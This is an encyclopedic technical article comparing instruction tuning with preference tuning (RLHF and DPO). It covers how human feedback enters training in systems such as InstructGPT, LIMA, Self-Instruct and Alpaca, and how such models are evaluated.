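# Instruction tuning without human feedback, and how it compares with preference tuning

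## How a language model is taught to follow instructions

Developers use two main methods, instruction tuning and preference tuning, to turn a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests. Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, while preference tuning trains it on judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers usually apply both, in that order. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose approach others followed, people wrote the example answers and made the judgements, which is expensive. Researchers have since replaced much of this human work with text from other models, and some have left out preference tuning.

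### What a base model does with a request

Both methods start from a base model, a neural network that has only been pretrained. In pretraining, a program feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. At each point in the text, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the program adjusts the network's parameters to make the token that came next more probable. The network generates text by repeatedly sampling a token from its output probabilities and appending it to the text so far.

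This procedure treats a request like any other text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that a base model may continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. The small base model in one of the book's exercises rambles and repeats the prompt. When prompted to translate a French sentence into English, GPT-3, the base model from which OpenAI made InstructGPT, could easily produce another French sentence instead. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) explains that the model's probabilities cover every way anyone might continue the text, and a bare request leaves many of those ways open.

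When given an open-ended task such as explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if completing a random web page, said Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). According to Fortune (2022), it might also write more requests of the same kind, which is how the text would continue if it came from a list of exercises. OpenAI noted in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that carefully written prompts could get GPT-3 to do what the user wanted, so some of the ability is there before any tuning. Newer base models are more flexible, which Lambert attributes to better mixtures of training data, but even a strong one can keep writing past the answer. In another of Lambert's examples, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the start of a sentence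 about who was president of the United States in 2006. It fills in George W. Bush, then continues with text about a governor, a senator, gambling law and the calendar.

### Learning from example answers

Instruction tuning continues the training on pairs of an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$. Somebody has to supply the whole answer. For the moon landing, a paid labeller might write something like the answer that Axios quotes from InstructGPT itself: some people travelled to the Moon, photographed it and sent the pictures home for everybody to look at. A second language model, the teacher, can write the answer instead. Either way the answer is a demonstration, and the loss that training minimises is the negative log-probability of that answer given the instruction:

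$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the general name for this kind of training. Training averages the loss over all the pairs. The loss is the same as in pretraining except that, as Lambert describes, it is not computed on the instruction's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict requests.

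The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the demonstration, given the tokens before it. Giving probability to a different explanation does not lower the loss, even if that explanation would suit a child just as well. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Most of the loss therefore comes from places where the demonstration differs from what the model would have produced anyway.

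InstructGPT's first stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 model, used about a million, most of them synthetic. The way a model responds changes with far less training than that. In Lambert's exercise, a one-billion-parameter base model rambles at first, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers that stop where they should.

### Learning from comparisons

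Preference tuning normally starts from the instruction-tuned model. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard account is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

First the model generates several answers to the same prompt. If the prompt asks it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one answer might say that people flew up in a rocket, walked around and came home, while another might set out the stages of the Apollo programme with dates. Both are on topic, but the second is of little use to a six-year-old.

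Next, a labeller judges which of the model's answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between six and 36 pairs per prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A language model can make these comparisons instead. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a model in that role the critic, and its judgements are AI feedback. People tend to find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a language model can need more computation to compare answers than to write one, because the critic has to process a longer input.

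The third step turns the verdicts into a score. A reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number $r(x, y)$, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links rewards to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

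The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. If the rocket story has a reward of 2 and the Apollo timetable a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that labellers will choose the story $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a single reward can't be interpreted by itself.

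Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the winner's reward is higher by 1, the pair contributes 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the timetable instead, the pair would contribute 1.31, and training would push the two rewards towards the opposite order. A probabilistic formula suits the data because labellers disagree. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons (unrelated to the 73% above). Reward models fitted to the choices of some of these labellers predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy, and the preferences of labellers left out of the fitting with 69.6%. The reward is therefore a rough estimate of human preferences, and the last step has to allow for that.

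In that last step the model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The training is on-policy: the answers come from the model as it currently is. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and 31,000 prompts, for which nobody had to supply any further verdicts. The quantity to maximise is

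$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model at the start of this step. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, also over the model's own answers. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start has $2.3\beta$ subtracted from its reward, where $\beta$ is set by the developer. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards texts unlike any that the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores are no longer accurate. The penalty also keeps the answers varied, since the model would otherwise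 tend to produce only a few high-scoring ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives both of these reasons and introduces a way to skip most of the procedure.

Their shortcut, DPO, rests on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes each answer's starting probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

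$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

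$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $d(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of answer $y$ since the start of this step. DPO needs the same preference judgments as RLHF, but no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It trains on a fixed set of pairs, pushing hardest on those the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Each update is meant to raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's, but Lambert reports that in practice both often fall, the loser's further. With $\beta = 0.1$, an implied reward difference of 1 requires $d(y_w)$ to exceed $d(y_l)$ by 10. If the winning answer is a hundred tokens long and the loser's probability doesn't change, making each winning token about 1.1 times as probable is enough.

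### Scoring answers when there is no key

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but an open-ended request, such as one about the moon landing, has no key. Such requests were more common in the InstructGPT prompts, where open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, and classification and question answering about 18%.

A direct way to evaluate a model is to ask people to compare its answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which they prefer the new model's answer, so 50% means the two models are equally preferred. Ouyang and colleagues used their own instruction-tuned model as the baseline and took test prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data. Chatbot Arena collects comparisons from the public. A user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better response, and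 the site converts the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. Win rates depend on the opponent, the prompts and the judge, so comparing them across papers is risky.

Human votes are too slow and expensive for everyday development, so researchers mostly use a language model as the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a fixed set of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model both answer each instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. The baseline in 2024 was GPT-4 Turbo. Earlier win rates, including those of Sharma and colleagues, are higher because the baseline was text-davinci-003, a much weaker OpenAI model. MT-Bench also uses GPT-4 as the judge, but there the judge normally scores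 each answer from 1 to 10, and every question has a follow-up that tests whether the model can keep a conversation going.

Judge models favour long answers. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by giving one version of GPT-4 different instructions about detail and comparing it with its own ordinary output. Told to be concise, it scored 22.9%. Told to give as much detail as possible, it scored 64.3%. Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, with the probability of a win modelled as

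$$\sigma\!\left((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term represents the quality of model $m$ relative to baseline $b$. The second depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation and flattened so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. The third represents the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the win rate of the same GPT-4 varies only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the ranking of models agrees better with Chatbot Arena's, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement is based on 38 models and falls just short of conventional statistical significance ($p = 0.07$). The correction also does not remove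 other superficial preferences, such as a preference for lists. People prefer longer answers too, so a measure can agree with human votes and still favor length. Still, the correction matters a good deal when comparing the two kinds of tuning, because the models that dropped most in the ranking were openly released ones that had gone through RLHF. A higher uncorrected win rate after preference tuning may partly reflect longer answers.

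IFEval uses prompts with constraints that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. The score is the share of these constraints that the model satisfies. This measure is objective but narrow. For example, an explanation of the moon landing meant for a child would pass a fifty-word limit if it were short enough, even if a child couldn't follow it.

### The question

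It is hard to measure how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from instruction tuning when people supply no ratings and few or no demonstrations, and how much preference tuning adds, because the two methods can differ in several ways at once. The judgement can come from a person or a model, the data can be answers or comparisons, and the training can imitate fixed texts or optimise what the model itself generates. These choices are largely independent. For example, a model can compare answers in place of a human labeller, and a developer can turn comparisons into demonstrations by keeping only the preferred answer from each pair. If a team replaces labellers' comparisons with answers written by GPT-4 and the model improves, the team cannot tell from that result alone whether the judge, the data or the training was responsible, because it changed all three.

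## What counts as doing without human feedback

Every language model depends on human judgement, because people wrote most of the text in its pretraining data and other people decided which text to keep. "Without human feedback" can therefore only mean without certain kinds of human judgement, and researchers differ on which kinds they exclude. Human judgement can enter in at least eight ways, listed here by how close people come to the answers of the model being trained, starting with the closest.

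1. Ratings: people compare or score the model's own answers, and the training uses their verdicts, as in RLHF.
2. Choice of checkpoint: a training run saves copies of the model (checkpoints) at intervals, and somebody looks at answers from several of them and keeps the best.
3. Demonstrations: people write answers for the model to imitate, without looking at its own.
4. Selection and filtering: people decide which existing answers go into the data, by hand or through a rule. The rule may itself rely on ratings, such as the votes of a website's users.
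5. Seed examples: people write a few examples and a language model produces many more like them.
6. Written principles: people describe a good answer in general terms and a critic applies the description, as in Anthropic's constitutional AI.
7. A tuned teacher: people rated the answers of some other model, and the new model imitates that one.
8. Assistant-style text in pretraining: the base model has trained on chatbot conversations or instruction data before anybody tunes it.

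Human feedback can influence a model directly while supplying little information. Using it to pick one of six checkpoints conveys at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits, less than one labeller's ranking of four answers ($\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits). A teacher model tuned on such rankings is a far less direct source, but it can pass on the effect of tens of thousands of them.

Feedback, in the ordinary sense, is a response to something already done. A demonstration doesn't qualify, because its writer never sees the model's answer. This suggests a strict definition, under which training does without human feedback if no person's rating of an answer affects the model's parameters, whether through labels, a reward model, a filter, the choice of a checkpoint or a teacher. Demonstrations and seed examples are still human input, but they belong in a separate count. Many more systems do without *direct*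 human feedback, a weaker condition that requires only that nobody rated that particular model's answers.

### Hard cases

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used no reward model or reinforcement learning, but human votes helped select 550 of its 1,000 training examples. It tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta on the 1,000 examples, and the tuned model's answers held up well against those of more heavily tuned systems. Of the examples, 400 come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. The researchers took high-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was at least 10, so the 400 answers received at least 4,000 upvotes in total. They picked another 150 examples, all creative writing, by hand from the most upvoted posts on a Reddit forum.

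These votes differ from a labeller's rankings because users were voting on other people's writing and the model is not trained on the losing answers. They are still human ratings, though how much they contributed is hard to tell. In a side experiment with a smaller model, leaving out the Stack Exchange filters lowered the score by about half a point on a six-point scale, but those filters also removed answers that were too short, too long or in the first person.

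LIMA also used some direct human feedback. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's ability to predict held-out text did not indicate the quality of its answers, so they chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data, using 50 prompts they had set aside. LIMA does without preference tuning, but it fails even the weaker test, although the choice of checkpoint supplied only a few bits of human feedback.

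InstructGPT's supervised model, trained in the first stage, has a similar history. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but the team trained it for 16 passes because the extra training improved both its reward model scores and people's ratings. They then used the reward model scores to select the final version. The team also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of language tasks rewritten as instructions, and again used the reward model to choose the checkpoints.

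The supervised InstructGPT models can accurately be called instruction-tuned, since their loss used no preference comparisons. But they were not made without human feedback, because the team chose which version to keep using a score fitted to human rankings. Preference data therefore already improved the supervised baseline a little, so comparing it with the final InstructGPT may slightly understate what such data can do.

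*SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to meeting the strict definition. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one example, and GPT-3 generated 52,445 instructions with answers from these seeds. They used GPT-3 before any tuning, so it had no labellers' preferences to pass on. Simple rules removed near-duplicates and malformed items. To measure quality, one researcher checked 200 examples by hand and found only 54% valid in every respect, but the faulty examples stayed in. The team then tuned GPT-3 on the data for two passes. The procedure used no human ratings of answers, and the only human demonstrations were the 175 seed examples, so the paper's description of its method as "almost annotation-free" seems fair.

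Wang and colleagues mainly compared their model with OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which they describe as a product of supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. OpenAI also trained that model on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The training used the ordinary imitation loss, but the labellers' ratings determined which answers the model imitated. It therefore learned from human feedback by either definition, even though it never went through reinforcement learning.

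### Feedback through a tuned teacher

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from the same 175 seeds but used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher. It wrote 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500, and the team tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. Five team members then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Nobody had rated Alpaca's answers during training, but text-davinci-003 was itself an RLHF model, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains.

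It is possible to say fairly exactly how the labellers' comparisons reach the student. Write $\pi_T$ for the teacher. The student's average loss on the teacher's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The entropy $H(\pi_T)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and the student can't change it. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher. If RLHF has worked perfectly, the teacher is the exact solution that DPO is derived from, with each answer's starting probability scaled by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward learned from labellers. The student's training target therefore depends on $r$, even though its training uses no reward model.

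Suppose that, before RLHF, the teacher was equally likely to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with the rocket story or with the Apollo timetable, and that the reward learned from labellers' choices is 1 higher for the story. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal teacher produces the story $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the timetable. A student trained on this teacher's answers will almost never see the timetable, so it learns the labellers' preference even though its data contains no comparisons.

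Real training falls short of this ideal. PPO only approximates the best solution, and a small student can't match a large teacher everywhere. Some traits clearly do carry over, though. Taori and colleagues note that Alpaca's answers are shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003's were short. Alpaca uses no direct human feedback, but it does not meet the strict definition. Its near-tie with its teacher suggests that imitation can cheaply copy much of what RLHF produced, at least on those prompts. The result doesn't show whether a model could have performed as well if nobody had rated anything.

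A tuned model can also pass on human feedback when it is used as a judge. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried training their models for between five and 20 passes over the data. They kept the setting with the highest win rate against GPT-3.5-turbo on a validation set, as judged by AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, so human feedback indirectly influenced how long the models were trained. Several of the paper's models were also trained on LIMA's answers, which reflect the choices of Stack Exchange voters.

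### Instruction data inside the base model

All of this assumes that the base model has not already trained on instruction data. That was reasonable for GPT-3 in 2020. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, chatbot transcripts have spread across the web, and developers have begun deliberately including instruction data in base model training. If a base model has already trained on a million answered instructions and a researcher tunes it on a thousand more, crediting the result to those thousand leaves out most of the human input.

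The accidental part looks small. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted stock chatbot phrases in four bodies of text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a 383-billion-token corpus from before chatbot transcripts were common. It occurs about 730 times in Dolma v1.7, a later corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, or 0.28 times per billion tokens. The Tülu 3 instruction data contain it about 1,700 times in only 0.65 billion tokens, nearly 10,000 times the rate in Dolma. The rate is higher still in the preference data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

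The density of stray transcripts in the pretraining data seems to matter. Šekrst tested a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whose pretraining corpus resembles Dolma v1.7. During pretraining, the model could already write chatbots into stories, and 74% of the texts in which it spoke as an AI came from prompts that set up a fictional scene. But it did not speak as an AI by default. Given the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", the finished base model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013, and instruction tuning raised this to 0.246. These results concern how a small model describes itself, so they are only indirect evidence on whether stray transcripts teach a model to follow instructions.

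People also wrote helpful replies before chatbots existed. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that about 2.7% of a sample of 10,000 texts from C4, a corpus built from a 2019 web crawl, are conversational. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment on two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers took the direction in each tuned model's internal activity that corresponds to its assistant character, and pushed the matching base model in that direction while it completed descriptions of itself. The base models tended to write as helpful kinds of people. This suggests that most of the assistant character comes from people in the pretraining text, and that the identity as an AI is added later. The evidence is not decisive, because both base models date from 2024 and their training data may also include chatbot text.

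The deliberate part is much bigger, and most of it comes in mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining run in which developers continue training on a smaller, better mixture of text while lowering the learning rate. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's mid-training pool includes 17.0 billion tokens from FLAN. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5.0 billion tokens of FLAN and 1.1 billion of Tülu 3's instruction data in the successor model's 100-billion-token mixture. The Tülu 3 data has about 1.45 million examples and is roughly 1,500 times the size of LIMA's training set of 750,000 tokens. Another 8.3 billion tokens are worked reasoning, much of it from models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini and QwQ.

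Very little of this training is visible from outside. Ai2 removed the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation because, in tests, a base model trained on them kept producing them in its answers. That model's score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the marking program could no longer find the answers. Without such tokens, a base model's formatting may not show that it has trained on a million instructions.

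Text from tuned chatbots also influenced which web pages went into Olmo 3's pretraining data, even if people wrote all of those pages. Ai2 scored pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included chatbot conversations (UltraChat and WildChat) and answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. It then repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times.

*Olmo 3* compares two mid-training runs of equal length, one with instruction data and worked reasoning and one without either. Including both raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Because the two kinds of data were added together and the tests have answer keys, the comparison doesn't show how much of an assistant's behaviour on open-ended tasks was present before tuning. Outsiders can't run such a test when developers don't disclose their data. Lambert reports that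 this lack of disclosure has confounded many early studies of reinforcement learning on the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. In some such studies, benchmark scores rose even when the rewards were random, which should only happen if a model has already trained on something very close to the test.

One way to control for instruction data in pretraining is to repeat the experiments on a different base model. Hewitt and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data Meta might have included instruction data in, and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, a weaker model whose developers had not intentionally included any. The two models led to similar conclusions, so deliberately included instruction data can't fully explain the results. The pretraining data of both may still contain stray web transcripts.

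Larger models with this kind of guarantee are rare. Arcee AI acknowledges in its announcement of *Trinity Large*, a 400-billion-parameter model, that most "base" releases contain some instruction data.

Arcee AI therefore also released TrueBase, a checkpoint taken after the first 10 trillion tokens of the run, before any instruction data was added. Even TrueBase was trained on some model-written text. The company reported more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, mostly rephrased material, for the full 17-trillion-token run. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the checkpoint, so if all the synthetic data was used, more than 1 trillion tokens of it must have gone into TrueBase. Developers normally use instruction-tuned models for such rephrasing.

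The most thorough control is to pretrain on text from before computers. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, along with a conversational version that uses no modern chat transcripts or instruction data. The instructions and answers for its tuning come from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, the developers then applied DPO to the model's own answers, with a language model as the judge. The base model is therefore about as free of human feedback as a model can be, but the conversational version is less so, because a capable judge has very probably gone through preference tuning itself. The developers also released a model with the same architecture and training compute but trained on modern text, so researchers can test how much the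 modern web contributes.

### The main systems on three axes

| System | Source of judgement | Form of data | Training method | Where human ratings enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, supervised model | Labellers | Answers | Imitation | Choice of checkpoint, through the reward model |
| InstructGPT, final model | Labellers | Comparisons | Optimisation of its own outputs | Directly, through the reward model |
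| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN or T0 | Makers of the task collections | Answers | Imitation | Choice of checkpoint, through the reward model |
| text-davinci-001 | Labellers | Answers, some model-written | Imitation | Choice of which model answers to imitate |
| LIMA | Researchers and website users | Answers | Imitation | Votes on the source texts; choice of checkpoint |
| Self-Instruct | Untuned GPT-3, guided by 175 human seeds | Answers | Imitation | Nowhere |
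| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | Answers | Imitation | Through the teacher |
| Constitutional AI | A model applying written principles for harmlessness; people for helpfulness | Answers, then comparisons | Imitation, then optimisation of its own outputs | Comparisons for helpfulness |
| talkie, conversational version | Writers of old reference works, then a judge model | Answers, then comparisons | Imitation, then DPO on its own outputs | Probably through the judge |

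## From collections of language tasks to open-ended requests

Around 2021, researchers began using instruction tuning to make language models perform standard language-processing tasks, such as translation and question answering, without examples in the prompt. They wanted models to follow kinds of instruction that were not in the tuning data, an ability called instruction generalisation. To measure it, they left whole types of task out of training and tested the model on those. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) distinguishes this goal of generalising to unseen tasks from that of InstructGPT and Alpaca, which is to handle unseen instructions of any sort, with no clear boundaries between tasks. A model can do well on unseen tasks and still handle open-ended requests badly, as OpenAI found in 2022 when it compared the two kinds of tuning data.

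### Testing on tasks left out of training

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned its items into instructions. In the natural language inference cluster, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A template might produce the question "If Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1969, does it follow that somebody has walked on the Moon?", with a fixed set of permitted answers. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive.

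The researchers then tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on the other clusters and tested it on the one they had left out. They repeated this with a fresh copy of the model for each cluster they tested. A dataset counted as unseen only if the training data contained nothing of the same type. When they tested inference, they also removed the closely related paraphrasing datasets from the training data.

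The tuned model, FLAN, outscored the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in its prompt. This count uses the FLAN template that did best on development data for each dataset. Training on many tasks does not explain the gain by itself. When Wei and colleagues tuned on the same data without instructions, using either bare inputs and outputs or inputs preceded only by the dataset's name, the model did substantially worse on held-out tasks. Tuning also helped little where an instruction adds nothing, as with seven tasks phrased as unfinished sentences, where FLAN beat its base model on only three.

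Training on more types of task generally improved results on new ones. FLAN's average score on three held-out clusters rose as the researchers went from one training cluster to seven, with no sign of levelling off. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a much larger scale. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each task with a written definition and a few examples. The team tuned T5, an open Google model, on part of the collection to produce Tk-Instruct, then tested it on 119 English tasks from held-out categories. They used ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. A three-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks and 54.3 after training on all 757 training tasks. Adding more examples of each task stopped helping at about 64.

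Researchers disagreed about how large a model must be to benefit from instruction tuning. FLAN's recipe improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it at eight billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that a small model might use all its capacity on the training tasks. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found a gain at three billion. Their main model, T0, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of 11 datasets from four held-out types of task, at a sixteenth of the size. They attributed the difference from FLAN's results either to T5's pretraining, in which the model fills gaps in a text, or to their more varied prompts, which 36 people had contributed.

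Wang (2025), in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, plots Tk-Instruct scores of 40.1 for the smallest T5 after tuning and 62.0 for the largest, while the largest T5 without instruction tuning scored 30.2. Like T0's results, these scores suggest that the harm to small models comes from FLAN's set-up rather than from a general limit.

These models' scores depended a good deal on whether the test prompts had the same format as the training prompts. A Tk-Instruct trained on prompts with two worked examples and no definition scored 49.3 on test prompts in that format, but 22.4 on prompts with only a definition. A model trained on definitions scored 45.0 on the definition-only prompts. T0 scored only 32.3 on the 119 tasks, barely above untuned T5, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspected that their style of instruction was too unlike the one T0 had trained on.

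The tests required little writing. In most of T0's tests, the researchers computed the probability the model gave to each permitted answer and took the highest, so it didn't have to write anything. ROUGE-L does score free text, but it does so by comparing the text with a reference answer, which works better for a short extract from a document than for a story. Google later expanded FLAN into Flan 2022 and used it to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports that a T5 tuned on Flan 2022 outscored the same model tuned on earlier collections in almost every setting, as well as a rival model 58 times its size. These comparisons also used standard benchmarks, so they don't show how such a model answers someone who wants a bedtime story or help with a letter.

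### OpenAI's comparison on customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues made the first direct comparison on open-ended requests. They tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on a sample of T0's, and kept a version of each that had been trained on 896,000 examples. They compared these two models with InstructGPT and with the model from its first stage, which was tuned on only about 13,000 demonstrations. Labellers compared the models' answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers.

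| Tuning data for 175B GPT-3 | How often labellers preferred it to the demonstration-tuned model | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT to it |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 29.8% | 78% |
| T0 | 26.8% | 79% |
| Demonstrations | Baseline | 73.4% |
| Demonstrations and rankings (InstructGPT) | 73.4% | – |

The margin of error is two percentage points for comparisons with the baseline and four for the 78% and 79%.

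The FLAN and T0 models lost at least 70% of their comparisons with the baseline, a larger gap than the paper's phrase "slightly worse" suggests. On a seven-point quality scale, they did about as well as untuned GPT-3 with a good prompt. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying out wordings for that prompt, and the one that scored highest on the reward model was used. So for these requests, training on nearly a million examples from task collections helped roughly as much as a couple of hours of prompt writing. More of the same data would probably not have helped, because the FLAN model's reward score levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

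InstructGPT trained on demonstrations instead of the task collections used for the FLAN model, and it then trained on rankings. The 78% reflects both differences, so it doesn't measure the effect of human feedback alone. Comparing each model with the demonstration-tuned baseline gives a rough split. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a difference in reward of $\log(p/(1-p))$. This puts FLAN 0.86 below the baseline, T0 1.00 below it and InstructGPT 1.01 above it. By this measure, better demonstrations account for about half of the gap between FLAN and InstructGPT, and rankings account for the other half.

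The split is only approximate. If the differences added up, InstructGPT would have beaten FLAN 87% of the time and T0 88% of the time, but it won 78% and 79%. One possible reason is that a single number for each model can't capture how prompts vary. If all the models give acceptable answers to an easy factual question, the labeller's choice is close to random.

### From task collections to demonstrations

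The FLAN, T0 and demonstration-tuned models started from the same base model and learned by imitation, and their checkpoints were all selected using the reward model. The 20-point gap between FLAN and the baseline therefore comes mainly from the data. The gap shows that imitation works much better on some data than on other data, but it can't show that a model needs human ratings, because neither model trained on any.

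Ouyang and colleagues attribute the gap to what public datasets cover. Researchers build these datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, whereas about 57% of the customers' prompts asked for generation or brainstorming. They add that public datasets can hardly match the variety of what real users type. The first difference could account for FLAN's 29.8% win rate if FLAN won about 15% of its comparisons with the baseline on generation and brainstorming prompts and half of those on all other prompts. But the paper doesn't break the win rates down by type of request, so this remains a guess.

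For the demonstrations, prompts that resembled customers' requests apparently worked well enough in place of customers' own. Customers had supplied only 1,430 of the training prompts that came with demonstrations. Labellers had written the rest, some to match uses people had described when applying for access to GPT-3.

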